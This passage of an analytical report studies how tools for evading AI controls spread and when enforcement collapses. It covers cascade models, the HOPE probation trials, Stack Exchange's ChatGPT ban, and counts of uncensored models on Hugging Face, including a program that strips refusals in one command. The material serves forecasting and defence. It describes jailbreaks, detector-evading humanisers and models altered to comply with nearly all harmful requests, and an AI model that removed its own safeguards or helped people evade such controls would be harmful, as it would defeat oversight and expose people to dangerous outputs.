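Few people know what share of a whole population uses a forbidden tool. In Watts (2002), *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, each person sees only their own contacts and adopts once a certain fraction of them has. Someone with k contacts and a threshold of at most 1/k will adopt as soon as a single contact does. Watts calls such people vulnerable. A single user can set off a very large cascade only if vulnerable people form a connected cluster that runs through the whole network, which requires

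Σ k(k − 1)ρₖpₖ / z > 1

Here pₖ is the share of people with k contacts, ρₖ is the probability that such a person is vulnerable, and z is the average number of contacts. The left side works like the reproduction number. It is the average number of new links along which the tool can spread for each link it has just crossed.

In Watts's main example, everyone has a threshold of 18%, so only people with five or fewer contacts are vulnerable. If links are random and people have four contacts on average, the left side of the cascade condition is about 1.7, and large cascades can happen. With an average of eight contacts, it is about 0.34, and large cascades can't happen because one user is too small a fraction of most people's contacts to meet their threshold. Very sparse networks also prevent large cascades, because too few people are connected for the tool to spread far.

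Cases near the upper limit are the hardest to forecast. Watts simulated networks of 1,000 people with an average of 6.14 contacts. In 1,000 trials, one cascade took over the network and all the others died out early. Nothing about that cascade's starting point would have distinguished it beforehand. Someone who had seen 999 tools fail to spread there would reasonably have concluded that the network was safe.

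Watts used randomly wired networks because they are easy to analyse, and acknowledged that real networks look different. In his model, people adopt something once a large enough fraction of their contacts have, which suits some evasion tools better than others. Someone who wants a working jailbreak prompt needs only one contact who has it, however many don't, so an epidemic model probably fits better. Watts's model better describes a student who is afraid of being the only one in the class to cheat.

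### How large a minority it takes

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) looked for a tipping point in the laboratory. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, players met in random pairs, looked at a picture of a face and typed a name for it. Both gained ten cents if the names matched and lost ten cents if they didn't. Each group soon settled on one name. Confederates of the researchers then began typing a different name and stuck to it until the end.

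Confederates made up at most 21% of five groups and at least 25% of the other five. In the groups with fewer confederates, on average only 6% of the ordinary players were using the new name at the end. In the groups with more, the new name spread to between 72% and 100% of ordinary players where confederates were 25% to 27% of the group, and to all of them where confederates were 31%. In one pair of groups, the new name succeeded in one and failed in the other, though they differed by only one confederate.

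The experiment is good evidence that tipping points exist, but the 25% figure does not carry over to evasion tools. Centola and colleagues do not expect it to be universal. *Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018) varies the assumptions of a model that correctly predicted about 80% of the players' choices. When simulated players based their choice on the last 12 names they had seen, the tipping point was 24.2%. It rose to about 40% when they remembered the last 100, and fell below 10% when they liked the new name twice as much as the old one.

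People who take up an evasion tool usually do so because they prefer the result, which would lower the tipping point, but the risk of punishment would raise it. The players earned money only by matching one another, whereas a student can benefit from a humaniser that nobody else uses. The confederates never gave up, while real early users often drop a tool as soon as it stops working.

### Hidden preferences

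All these models assume that people can see what others are doing. *Sparks and prairie fires*, by the economist Timur Kuran (1989), considers what happens when people hide what they want. It begins with three revolutions that surprised the people closest to them: France in 1789, Russia in February 1917 and Iran in 1978–79. Sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fled, a CIA study concluded that his position was very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, privately told associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. That December, Khomeini's aides were still looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out.

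Kuran argues that people who dislike a government support it in public for as long as the opposition looks weak. Pretending gets more unpleasant the more they dislike the government, but open dissent would be worse for them. They switch sides when they expect enough others to do the same. In one of Kuran's worked cases, people would have to believe that the opposition had 50% support before its growth became self-sustaining. In another, 20% would be enough. Visible support for the opposition is zero in both cases, so a country can move from the first to the second without any outward change. Its citizens will miss the change too, since each knows only their own mind. Once the government falls, people admit that they hated it, and the collapse looks inevitable in hindsight.

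That last step also makes the theory hard to refute, because a historian can find hidden discontent after almost any revolution. Still, prediction is not hopeless. Kuran defines a private preference as the position a person would take in a secret ballot, so a sufficiently anonymous survey could measure it. Comparing the answers with people's guesses about everyone else's views would show how much support for a rule was pretence.

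The argument applies most directly to people who keep an AI control they no longer believe in, such as lecturers who enforce a detector policy while privately distrusting the detector. Their support could collapse quickly and lead the institution to withdraw the control. Users of humanisers hide their behaviour rather than their beliefs. Others then underestimate how common the tools are, and some hold back even though the true number of users has passed their threshold. Granovetter made this point about villagers who kept quiet about using contraception. Researchers who publicise a survey showing that half of all students use humanisers could therefore persuade more students to start.

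### Can anyone predict what will spread?

Granovetter describes David Dozier's early attempt, in 1977, to forecast with thresholds. Dozier had records of when women in 23 Korean villages first used family planning. He used 18 villages to work out how a woman's threshold depended on her circumstances, then predicted adoption in the other five. When those circumstances explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, the predictions were worse than those of ordinary regression. When they explained more than half, the predictions were far better, and many were almost exactly right. But some of the information could not have been collected before the women adopted family planning, so this was not a true forecast.

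*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) reports an experiment, known as the Music Lab, that tested predictability directly. On a website, 14,341 participants could listen to, rate and download 48 unknown songs. Some saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers randomly split the others into eight separate "worlds" and also showed them how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. All songs started with zero downloads, so any large difference between the worlds had to come from chance and copying.

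Popular songs were more dominant in all eight worlds than among people who chose independently, and a song's share of downloads varied more between worlds than between independent groups. Both effects grew when the researchers listed the songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them over a grid. The best songs (judged by the independent choices) rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. More information about the songs or the listeners would not have removed this uncertainty. *Leading the Herd Astray* reports a follow-up with 12,207 participants in which researchers inverted the popularity shown for the songs. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. Inflated download counts could presumably make an evasion tool popular in the same way.

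These results suggest that forecasters should be wary of predicting which humaniser will become most popular. That may not matter for the control, since a detector is equally undermined whether students all use one humaniser or split across ten, and the Music Lab experiment gives no reason to think that total use is as unpredictable as the ranking. Evasion tools also differ more clearly in quality than pop songs do, because some work and others don't, so their ranking should be somewhat more predictable than the songs' ranking was.

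Long chains of copying are rare. Goel, Watts and Goldstein (2012), in *The Structure of Online Diffusion Networks*, traced how products and content spread in seven online settings, including communication platforms and networked games. Goel's summary on Messy Matters, *This Post Won't Go Viral*, gives figures for six of them. In 70% to 95% of cases, someone adopted and none of their contacts followed. Only 1% to 4% of cases spread beyond the first adopter's direct contacts. Most adopters either had no visible influence from a contact or were one step from someone who had adopted independently.

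A steep adoption curve does not show that a tool spread from friend to friend like a virus. Threshold models can explain adoption without such a chain, since a student who reacts to the general impression that "everyone is doing it" has not copied any one person. A tool can also become popular through one large broadcast, such as a video with a million viewers, and reach the same total as one that spread from person to person. *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, by Goel, Hofman and colleagues, proposed a measure that runs from a single broadcast to spread over many generations, with each person responsible for only a fraction of the adoptions.

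### Copying or a common shock?

When it starts to rain, people in the street put up their umbrellas at the same time without copying one another. Granovetter borrowed this example from Max Weber to show where threshold models stop being interesting. An easier evasion tool could prompt many people to act at once, as the rain does. If thousands of people already wanted one and each adopted it independently when it arrived, the adoption curve would jump just as it does when copying passes a tipping point.

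The order in which people adopt a tool can't show whether they copied one another. Suppose 100 students see the same advertisement and start using a humaniser one by one over a month, without knowing about each other. If each student's threshold is set to the number who started earlier, the thresholds run from 0 to 99, exactly as in Granovetter's first crowd, although nobody copied anybody. Granovetter suggested this way of estimating thresholds from adoption dates but called it tautological, because it fits any sequence.

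The number of new uncensored models jumped in November 2025, when a program that automates the work came into use. This common shock is the natural explanation, but model makers may also have noticed one another's output and joined in, and monthly totals would look the same either way. The two causes can also combine, as in the bell-curve example above, where a slightly easier tool lowered the mean threshold by one point and copying produced the rest of the increase. Overloaded enforcers can create a similar feedback even among people who never observe one another, because each breach lowers the risk for the next person.

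Defenders need to know whether copying or a common shock drives adoption. Where people copy one another, removing early users or hiding download counts may keep a tool below its tipping point, and the tool's early growth gives some warning. Those two measures do little against a common shock. For warning of one, defenders have to watch for new tools, since the adoption curve may be flat until the day one appears.

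The cleanest evidence of copying would come from an experiment like the Music Lab. A site that hosts models could show download counts to a random half of its visitors and hide them from the rest. Both halves would experience the same outside events, so any difference in what they downloaded would have to come from seeing other people's choices.

Comparisons between separate groups are easier to get. If 1,000 students each had an independent 30% chance of taking up a new tool, the share who did so would fall between about 27% and 33% in 95% of cases. If two similar universities ended up at 5% and 60% after the same release, that would suggest copying, provided that nothing else important differed between them. Timing also helps distinguish copying from a common shock, because a shock should reach both universities at once, while copying may take off in one long before the other.

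Records of who knew whom and when each person adopted would be more informative than group totals, but they can't by themselves show that people copied one another. Friends tend to have similar tastes and read the same websites, so they may adopt one after another without copying.

The end of a shock can also help distinguish copying from independent adoption. Suppose a developer blocks an easy method of evading a control. If people had adopted it independently, use of evasion tools should fall back to roughly its old level. If copying had carried use past a tipping point, many people should move to a more awkward substitute, because they still see others evading the control. Download counts therefore have to include substitutes as well as the blocked tool.

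## How limited enforcement gives way as violations multiply

People who break a rule can make it safer for others to do the same, even if they never see one another do it. If an overseer can punish 50 people a week, a lone violator is certain to be punished, but if 500 people break the rule that week, each has a 90% chance of going unpunished. Mark Kleiman and Beau Kilmer modelled this effect for crime in *The Dynamics of Deterrence* (2009). A university's misconduct office or a team of volunteer moderators is in much the same position when violations of AI rules outnumber the cases it can handle.

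Kleiman's *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, describes the smallest possible case. Al and Bob can each pay $10 to comply with a rule or risk a $15 penalty, and the enforcer can punish only one of them per round. If one complies, cheating would cost the other $15, so he complies too. If both cheat, the enforcer picks one at random, so cheating costs each of them $7.50 on average, which is less than complying. Al moves first, knows that Bob will cheat if he does, and cheats. Each round then has two violations and one punishment. If the enforcer could punish both, neither would cheat, so a greater capacity to punish can lead to fewer punishments.

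### A thousand users and fifty punishments

The same thing happens in larger groups. Suppose 1,000 people are subject to a rule on AI use, the overseer can punish 50 violators a week, and each violator punished loses 20 units. Gains from cheating are spread evenly from 0 to 10 units, so 100 people gain less than 1, another 100 gain between 1 and 2, and so on. Each person cheats if their gain is larger than the penalty they expect based on last week's odds of punishment.

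If V people cheated last week, and V is at least 50, the chance of punishment was 50/V and the expected penalty was 20 × 50/V, or 1,000/V. Every unit of expected penalty deters 100 people, so the number who cheat this week is

V(next week) = 1,000 − 100,000/V

If V is below 100, the expected penalty is more than anyone could gain, and nobody cheats the following week.

The number of violators stays the same from week to week when

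V² − 1,000V + 100,000 = 0

The solutions are about 113 and 887 violators. At 887, each violator has a 5.6% chance of punishment and an expected penalty of 1.13, so only the people with the least to gain from violating comply. That state and full compliance are both stable, and 113 violators is the tipping point between them.

| Week | Violators, starting from 110 | Violators, starting from 120 |
|---|---|---|
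| 0 | 110 | 120 |
| 1 | 91 | 167 |
| 2 | 0 | 400 |
| 3 | 0 | 750 |
| 4 | 0 | 867 |

Starting with ten more violators is enough to make the rule collapse. In the right-hand column, the overseer punishes 50 people every week, whether there are 120 violators or 867, so weekly punishment counts would look normal while the rule collapsed. Detecting the change would require counting unhandled cases or spot-checking what people were doing.

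This is a threshold model like Granovetter's, except that enforcement sets the thresholds. Someone who gains 5 units from cheating will start once there are more than 200 violators, because the expected penalty then drops below 5. Doubling the overseer's capacity would double that person's threshold to 400.

The collapse takes only a few weeks because everyone in the example immediately learns the previous week's odds of being caught. Kleiman (2005) points out in *When Brute Force Fails* that real people take time to notice a change in risk. If only a tenth of the users reconsidered each week, violations would take 15 weeks instead of three to rise from 120 to more than 500. A defender's warning time therefore depends partly on how quickly users learn that the odds of being caught have fallen.

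The rule also weakens as the number of users grows, even if their habits don't change. With 50 punishments a week, the tipping point is 113 violators out of 1,000 users (11%), 106 out of 2,000 (about 5%) and 101 out of 10,000 (1%). A platform that grows tenfold without hiring moderators could reach the tipping point with a share of violators that it would once have handled easily.

### Getting compliance back

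For a weekly capacity of C punishments, the steady levels come from

V² − 1,000V + 2,000C = 0

This has solutions only if C is at most 125.

| Punishments a week | Tipping point | Level of mass violation |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 53 | 947 |
| 50 | 113 | 887 |
| 75 | 184 | 816 |
| 100 | 276 | 724 |
| 120 | 400 | 600 |
| 130 | none | none |

An overseer who could maintain compliance with 50 punishments a week therefore needs more than 125, or 2.5 times as many, to restore it after a collapse. The extra capacity can be temporary, but 120 punishments a week would not be enough. The number of violators would fall from 887 to about 600, stay there during the crackdown, and climb back to 887 afterwards. Observers still found many unlabelled AI videos after China's labelling campaigns, which may have been too small to restore compliance, although other explanations fit equally well.

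A crackdown only slightly above the minimum is slow and harsh. At 130 punishments a week, the last violator gives up after 14 weeks and 1,820 punishments. At 200 a week, it takes three weeks and 600 punishments. Kleiman draws a similar conclusion from a parking example. A thousand commuters can pay $10 to park legally or risk a $30 ticket, and one ticket-writer can issue 100 tickets a day. If all the commuters park illegally, the expected fine is $3, so none has a reason to stop. Four ticket-writers would raise it to $12, enough to make legal parking cheaper. Kleiman suspects that ten would cost less in the end because they would work much faster, since drivers notice a certain ticket sooner than a likely one.

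Kleiman's other remedy, announcing who will be punished first, needs no extra capacity. If the enforcer announces that Al will be punished whenever both men cheat, Al complies. Bob is then the only possible target, so he complies too. In the larger example, the overseer could announce that all 50 punishments will go to one group of 100 users. Even if the whole group cheats, each member's expected penalty is 10, which is as much as anyone can gain, so they stop. The overseer keeps them first in line for punishment and adds another hundred users each week. After ten weeks everyone complies, and the overseer has punished no more people per week than before. A university could do this one course at a time, though the students in the first course might reasonably object.

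Even after compliance is restored, enforcement will fail again if more than 113 people cheat in the same week. Kleiman concedes this about the parking lot but expects commuters to test the new regime one by one unless they hold a meeting to coordinate. The release of a popular evasion tool could also lead many people to cheat at once, and so could people copying one another.

### Probation in Hawaii and on the mainland

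The best evidence on these ideas comes from criminal probation. In 2004 Steven Alm, a judge in Honolulu, started Hawaii's Opportunity Probation with Enforcement (HOPE). Probation officers there often had more than 180 cases each and let violations accumulate before they acted. Under HOPE, probationers received a formal warning in court and then took random drug tests, six times a month at first. Each violation was supposed to bring a few days in jail almost immediately.

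*Managing Drug Involved Probationers with Swift and Certain Sanctions* (Hawken and Kleiman, 2009) reports a randomised trial that put 330 probationers on HOPE and left 163 on ordinary probation. As the theory predicts, the HOPE group had both less crime and less punishment. Over the following year, HOPE probationers missed an average of 9% of their appointments, against 23% for the others, and failed 13% of their drug tests, against 46%. Police rearrested 21% of the HOPE group, against 47%, and courts sentenced them to an average of 138 days behind bars, against 267.

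Alm also expanded the programme roughly as Kleiman recommends, starting with 35 probationers and taking four years to reach 1,500. Hawken and Kleiman explain that the courts can punish consistently only while most participants behave, and that each newcomer needs a lot of supervision for the first month or two.

The effects lasted, though some of them shrank. *HOPE II* (Hawken, Kulick and colleagues, 2016) followed the same people for 76 months. By then, 13% of the HOPE group had returned to prison, against 27% of the others, but the gap in new criminal charges had narrowed to 0.91 per person against 1.12. Enforcement had also become less strict than probationers believed. The courts punished only about 65% of recorded violations, while the 38 HOPE probationers who answered a survey thought punishment was almost certain. A reputation for strictness can evidently keep people compliant for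 some time after enforcement weakens. A forecaster could therefore miss the weakening, because there would be few violations until people learned how often they were actually punished.

A larger trial failed to reproduce the main results. Lattimore, Dawes and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of the Honest Opportunity Probation with Enforcement Demonstration Field Experiment*, tested the programme on 1,504 probationers in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas, and concluded that it had not reduced reoffending. According to the National Institute of Justice's *Rigorous Multi-Site Evaluation Finds HOPE Probation Model Offers No Advantage* (2018), police rearrested 40% of the HOPE group and 44% of the group on ordinary probation. Courts revoked the probation of 25% of the HOPE group and 22% of the ordinary group, and reconvicted 28% of the HOPE group and 26% of the ordinary group.

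Poor execution is unlikely to be the reason, since the four sites generally followed the Hawaiian model closely. Straight Talk on Evidence reviewed the trial, found it well conducted, and suggested that HOPE's spread to 28 states may have been premature.

Part of the explanation may be the kind of probation HOPE replaced. Hawaii's courts were about eight times as likely to punish a HOPE probationer as an ordinary one for each of the first five recorded violations. Ordinary probation there was close to the overloaded state in the worked example, so it had a lot of room for improvement. If ordinary probation elsewhere punished people more reliably, HOPE would have added less. But the four mainland sites ran ordinary probation in different ways and still got similar results, which led Lattimore and colleagues to doubt that widely adopting programmes like HOPE would bring substantial improvements.

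The results also depend on which behaviour is measured. On the mainland, 30% of HOPE probationers missed a visit to their officer, against 44% of the others, so the certainty of punishment improved attendance. But HOPE probationers were more likely to have at least one recorded violation (89% against 82%). Frequent drug tests find violations that ordinary probation would miss, so the higher figure doesn't show that people behaved worse. Similarly, if a university bought a better AI detector, recorded cheating could rise while actual cheating fell.

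The two trials tested the assumption that people break fewer rules when punishment is more certain, but not the tipping point. The assumption held for attendance in both trials but for rearrests only in Hawaii. Both trials compared individuals under strict and ordinary supervision, whereas tipping happens to a whole caseload. A direct test would temporarily increase enforcement in some probation offices but not in others, then check whether violations stayed low after the extra staff had left. A forecaster can take the possibility of a sudden collapse seriously without trusting any particular number of violators or punishments, since the response to the same enforcement seems to differ from place to place.

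Some people may not respond to the threat of penalties at all. Kleiman and Kilmer require potential offenders to be "sufficiently deterrable", and a fairly small minority who aren't can ruin the result. In HOPE's pilot, more than half of the participants had no violations in their first year, but 22% had at least three. Suppose that in the worked example 101 of the 1,000 users cheat every week whatever the risk. Their violations alone push the expected penalty just below 10, which tempts the others who are keenest to cheat, and violations then climb to about 900. Full compliance by the remaining 899 is no longer stable, wherever violations start, unless the overseer gets more capacity or finds some other way to deal with the 101.

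### Stack Exchange after its ban

The moderators of Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, banned answers written with ChatGPT in December 2022, five days after its release. They complained that the answers sounded convincing but often contained mistakes, and that users posted them too quickly for volunteers to keep up. Within weeks, many other sites in the Stack Exchange network had announced similar rules.

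*Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (Liu, 2026) examined 3.8 million answers posted on 170 Stack Exchange sites, excluding Stack Overflow, between January 2019 and March 2024. Liu tracked 56 words that language models overuse, such as "crucial" and "ensure". From the second quarter of 2023, these words appeared in about 14% more answers than the earlier trend implied. For comparison, Liu made 1,000 lists of ordinary words that had previously been equally common, and the largest rise for any list was about 7%.

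The rise varied widely across sites. Liu ranked sites by the share of pre-ChatGPT answers that were edited within 30 days of posting. On the least edited third of sites, AI-typical words rose about 29% relative to ordinary words. They rose about 8% on the middle third and did not change on the most edited third.

Liu's further results are evidence against the idea that the ban held where enough people were checking and editing answers. The pattern follows how often authors edited their own answers, and edits by other users add little to it. It also appears among answers that nobody ever edited. Authors who keep revising their work may have had less use for a chatbot. The least edited sites were mostly small forums about particular products and technologies, where AI answers may have been more useful and moderators more tolerant.

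Liu could not observe who used AI, and cautions that the differences in vocabulary may reflect either different amounts of AI use or different habits of writing and revising. Liu also had no record of which sites had adopted a ban, so the figures cannot be used to judge whether the bans worked.

The dates in Liu's study are weak evidence about enforcement capacity. In May 2023, moderators across the network were told to stop relying on AI detectors, and from June to August many of them were on strike. If enforcement had been holding AI answers back, these events should have let many more through. But the AI-typical words were already about 14% above trend in the second quarter and were still near that level the following March. The second quarter overlaps with the start of the strike, and word counts are a crude measure, so a modest effect could have gone unnoticed. A collapse in enforcement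 like the one in the worked example, where violators rose from 120 to 867, would have been harder to miss, unless it had already happened by the spring.

### Anonymous users and controls without a queue

An overseer can deter only people it can find. In the worked example, a penalty of 20 deters someone who gains 10 from a violation only if the chance of punishment is at least 50%. If the overseer could trace only 40% of breaches to a person, the expected penalty would never exceed 8, however many staff it had, and the 200 people who gain more than that would cheat. With 50 punishments a week, 200 violators is already past the tipping point, so most of the others would then cheat too.

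Uncertainty about who committed a violation can also lead to more violations. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2018) models a defender who gets only a rough indication of who is behind a cyberattack and is worse off if it retaliates against an innocent party. In the model, if one attacker becomes more aggressive, all the others do too, because suspicion shifts to that attacker and the rest can attack more safely. This happens even with no limit on the number of punishments.

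Penalties on anonymous users also tend to be small. When a platform closes an account, the user can often open another within minutes. If that makes the penalty 1 unit instead of 20, at least 900 of the 1,000 people in the example will cheat even when they are certain to lose the account, so hiring moderators would make almost no difference. The same is true when a site removes an uncensored model but the uploader still has the file.

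The example also assumes that the overseer never punishes the innocent. If 1% of compliant users triggered a false alarm each week, a fully compliant population of 1,000 would produce ten cases a week, taking up a fifth of the overseer's capacity. False accusations also weaken deterrence, because people who comply may still be punished. They can also end a control even when there are too few violators to overwhelm the overseer, as happened at universities that dropped their AI detectors over concerns about accuracy.

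Other controls have no queue of cases to overload. *Preventing crime waves* (Bond and Hagerty, 2009) attributes multiple stable states to enforcement resources that an authority sets in advance and can't expand when violations rise. That describes a misconduct board or a team of moderators fairly well. A chatbot's refusals work differently, because the model evaluates every request as it arrives and can refuse the millionth as easily as the first. A jailbreak defeats those refusals even for its first user, and an uncensored model on a private computer has no overseer.

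## Uncensored open-weight language models

Nobody can observe uncensored models on private computers, so researchers estimate their spread by counting uploads and downloads on Hugging Face. Four such counts, published between August 2025 and September 2026, range from about 6,000 to about 12,000 models. Two also give download figures, which come to 43 million and 179 million. Much of the difference comes from what each count includes.

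### What the four counts include

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 17,104 language models, most of which the researchers found by searching for terms such as "uncensored". They traced each model back to the models and training data it came from, and trained a classifier on these relationships. The classifier labelled 11,598 of the models uncensored as of 1 July 2025. The researchers then sent harmful requests to a random sample of 84 and confirmed that all of them were uncensored.

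Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, used keywords to find 8,608 repositories by 9 September 2025. A repository is a folder on the site that usually holds one model. Some of the keywords were broad, such as "roleplay", which presumably also turns up models built for writing fiction.

10a Labs searched by keyword and crawled the accounts of 15 prolific makers, then accepted 12,360 of the 17,727 candidates. These were 3,471 originals, 8,164 repackaged copies, 547 blends of several models and 178 data sets. A repackaged copy is usually a compressed version of someone else's model that runs on an ordinary computer.

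NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* gives the narrowest count, of models altered with one particular technique. Hugging Face listed over 6,000 of them in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024.

| Count | Period | Models | Repackaged copies | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | March 2022 to July 2025 | 11,598 | 8,647 | 2,951 |
| Sokhansanj | Up to September 2025 | 8,608 | About 4,600 | About 4,000 |
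| 10a Labs | January 2024 to early March 2026 | 12,182 | 8,164 | 4,018 |
| NPR | On the site in May 2026, one technique | Over 6,000 | Not separated | Not separated |

The totals from Lin and colleagues and 10a Labs are similar largely by coincidence, because the two periods overlap by only 18 months. More than half of the entries in all three research counts are copies, so a forecast of the total would mostly predict how active repackagers will be. Without the copies, each study has between about 3,000 and 4,000 models.

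The tenfold growth that NPR reported covers only models made with one technique, and it partly reflects makers switching to that technique from others. In July 2025 Lin and colleagues could attribute 548 models to it and 1,620 to methods based on further training. By May 2026, according to researchers whom NPR cites, it had overtaken all other techniques combined. The total number of uncensored models may therefore have grown much less than tenfold.

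Counts that depend on labels also miss models. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the site held more than 6,500 models with any of three common labels in July 2026, little more than half the number 10a Labs had counted by March. The more likely explanation is that many uploaders don't use the labels, though some repositories may have disappeared between the two counts. In tests by Lin and colleagues, keyword matching sorted about 74% of models correctly, while their own classifier sorted about 99% correctly. The comparison probably makes the classifier look better than it is, because they took the correct answers from the makers' own tags and descriptions.

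### 43 million downloads or 179 million

Sokhansanj counted 43.1 million downloads but had no figure for 837 of the repositories. Lin and colleagues give an average of 15,461 downloads per model. Multiplying that by 11,598 models gives about 179 million, more than four times Sokhansanj's count, although Lin and colleagues' data end two months earlier.

Their ten most downloaded models explain a large part of the gap. These have 85 million downloads, or 47% of the total. Seven of the ten, with 72.6 million downloads, are ordinary models that nobody had altered. Three of these are versions of Mistral 7B, from the French company Mistral AI, and four are older models from the research group EleutherAI.

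Lin and colleagues include them because they define an uncensored model as one without proper safeguards, whether somebody removed the safeguards or the developer never added any. That definition makes sense for a study of crime, since one of the EleutherAI models has reportedly powered several commercial services for criminals. But most people who download Mistral 7B presumably just want a free language model, so its downloads are very weak evidence of demand for evasion. If only altered models count as uncensored, these seven should be excluded.

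That leaves about 107 million downloads, still two and a half times Sokhansanj's figure. The rest of the gap may have the same cause. Lin and colleagues found 25 models with over a million downloads each, so at least 15 of them are outside the top ten, and some of those may also be unaltered. A keyword search would miss any model whose name and description don't mention missing safeguards.

The apparent size of the problem depends on how uncensored models are defined. *Economies of Open Intelligence* counts 2.2 billion downloads across the whole site. Uncensored models would make up about 2% of these by Sokhansanj's count and about 8% by that of Lin and colleagues. Sokhansanj also points out that one ordinary model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million downloads, nearly as many as all the uncensored models in the data set combined.

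Both studies found that a few models and accounts receive most of the downloads. Only 7.9% of the models Lin and colleagues counted had passed 10,000 downloads, so the average of 15,461 is well above the figure for most models. In Sokhansanj's data, five accounts received 61% of all downloads and twenty received 86%. A forecast of total downloads therefore depends mostly on a handful of accounts, and one popular release could make it wrong.

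Neither total is a count of people. Sokhansanj notes that someone who runs a model on a new cloud machine each time has to download it again. On the other hand, Lin and colleagues identified 52 websites that run uncensored models for their visitors. One of them, an erotic role-play service, had over 14,000 active users according to its own chat server, but its operator needed to download each model only once.

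### A forecast for the winter of 2025–26

In Sokhansanj's monthly figures, new uncensored models appeared at an increasing rate through 2024, but growth slowed in 2025. Earlier jumps tended to follow the release of major new base models, which gave makers something new to alter. Sokhansanj suggested growth slowed because fewer notable base models were coming out. In October 2025, a forecaster would have had good reason to expect output to stay level or fall.

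The monthly number of original uncensored models jumped in November 2025, when a new program reduced the work of making one to a single command. Until then, it had required some knowledge of how language models work inside. The average was about 89 a month over the earlier 22 months, according to 10a Labs, and about 338 a month over the next 4.5 months.

None of the studies tested a forecast on these figures. Extending the old rate for 4.5 months gives 400 originals, but about 1,520 appeared, so that forecast would have been too low by a factor of 3.8.

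The forecast would have been wrong even if it had allowed for growth. If output had started at 89 a month and doubled every six months, about 525 originals would have appeared. To reach 1,520, output would have had to double about every six weeks, and nothing in the 2025 data suggested growth that fast.

A forecaster could instead have overestimated growth by extending the earlier trend. Lin and colleagues counted 42 new models in April 2023 and 872 in March 2025, including copies, so the monthly number doubled about every five months. Extending that trend to February 2026 gives about 3,700 new models a month. 10a Labs reports that monthly uploads peaked at between 879 and 1,077 in early 2026. The two studies don't count exactly the same things, but the forecast would have been three to four times too high.

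| Forecast | Predicted | Counted |
|---|---|---|
| Originals over 4.5 months, at the earlier average rate | 400 | About 1,520 |
| New accounts making originals over 4.5 months, at the earlier average rate | 131 | At least 415 |
| All uploads a month in early 2026, from the growth of 2023–25 | 3,700 | 879 to 1,077 |

The second row of the table counts makers instead of models, which is closer to what models of adoption describe. About 640 accounts had published an original model before November, an average of 29 new accounts a month. By early March there were at least 1,055. The increase was 3.2 times what the earlier rate predicted, so the jump was not just a few enthusiasts publishing more.

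10a Labs could count only the models still on the site when it looked, so if many older ones had been deleted, the earlier rate would seem too low. But deletions are very unlikely to explain the whole jump, because nearly three quarters of the earlier originals, including those published in October 2025, would have had to disappear while those published in November survived.

### How much the program explains

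The program affected supply immediately. It accounted for none of the originals made in October 2025, 132 of about 238 (55.5%) in November, and 54% in the first quarter of 2026.

The program's share rose suddenly and then stayed level, which fits a single event that affected many makers at once better than makers mostly learning about it from one another. In that case, the share should have climbed over several months. Makers may still have copied one another later, since total output kept growing after November, to an average of about 367 originals a month.

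Other output also grew. The program accounts for about 54% of the 1,520 originals, or roughly 820. That leaves about 700 made in other ways, compared with the 400 the forecast had allowed for, so the forecast would have been well short even without the program's output.

A similar doubt applies to 10a Labs' claim that the program expanded the group of people who make uncensored models. The program's users published an average of 4.6 models each, so 820 models would have come from about 180 accounts. Even if all of those accounts were new, they would make up fewer than half of the 415 newcomers.

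Some of the remaining models may also have come from the program, since 21% of all originals carry no sign of how their makers produced them, and another 17% show the general technique but not the program used. Or something else, such as new base models or press coverage, may have drawn people in during the same months. The published figures can't distinguish between these explanations, so the program's share of the jump could be anywhere from about half to nearly all.

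Anyone relying on GitHub bookmarks for warning would have noticed the program about three months after it had changed the supply of uncensored models. *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb* (Orr, 2026) plots the number of users who had bookmarked the program, which was close to zero in October 2025, rose steeply only after February 2026, and passed 15,000 in April.

Those bookmarks may also reflect a kind of use that the other counts miss. Someone who alters a model at home doesn't have to download an uncensored one or upload the result, so on Hugging Face that person looks like any other user of the ordinary model.

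The number of models also doesn't measure how well their makers removed the refusals. Sokhansanj tested 20 altered models, which complied with 80% of harmful requests on average, and five unaltered ones, which complied with 19%. Orr, whose company sells AI security services, used the new program on six models and reports that they then complied with 96% to 100%. Sokhansanj and Orr used different requests, so their results aren't strictly comparable. But if the newer models are more compliant, more changed that winter than the count reflects.

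### What a Bass curve could have foreseen

Suppose that a forecaster fitting a Bass curve in September 2025 had assumed the slowdown marked the peak in new originals. About 1,780 had appeared since January 2024, at 89 a month for 20 months. New additions on a Bass curve peak just before the total reaches half its saturation level, so the forecaster would have predicted saturation at a little over 3,560. The curve falls about as gradually as it rises, so the predicted total would have approached that level only around the middle of 2027.

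The count reached 3,471 in early March 2026. In six months, makers had produced nearly all that the curve projected for the next twenty months, and they were still publishing at almost four times the old rate. The example ignores originals from before 2024, but including them would raise the saturation level without making the curve rise any faster.

Better data would not have solved this, because the Bass model describes how a fixed group of people take up a product that stays the same. The new program changed the product by making the work much easier, and it enlarged the group of people who could do it. Neither change appeared in the monthly totals before November. The saturation level also has little meaning for models, since every new base model gives makers something else to alter, and one maker can publish dozens of altered models.

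Restarting the curve in November would have helped only a little. After one month, the forecaster would have had a rough value for the product pm (132 originals a month) but could not have told whether output was about to double or die away.

A fitted curve would still have been useful as a baseline. The forecast for November was 89 originals and the actual count was 238, so a forecaster who updated monthly could have seen at once that the old forecast no longer held. The forecaster could not have identified the cause from the size of the jump alone, because a popular new base model can also produce a jump, but more than half of the new models carried the program's label, which would have made the cause fairly clear.

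### Use grew before supply did

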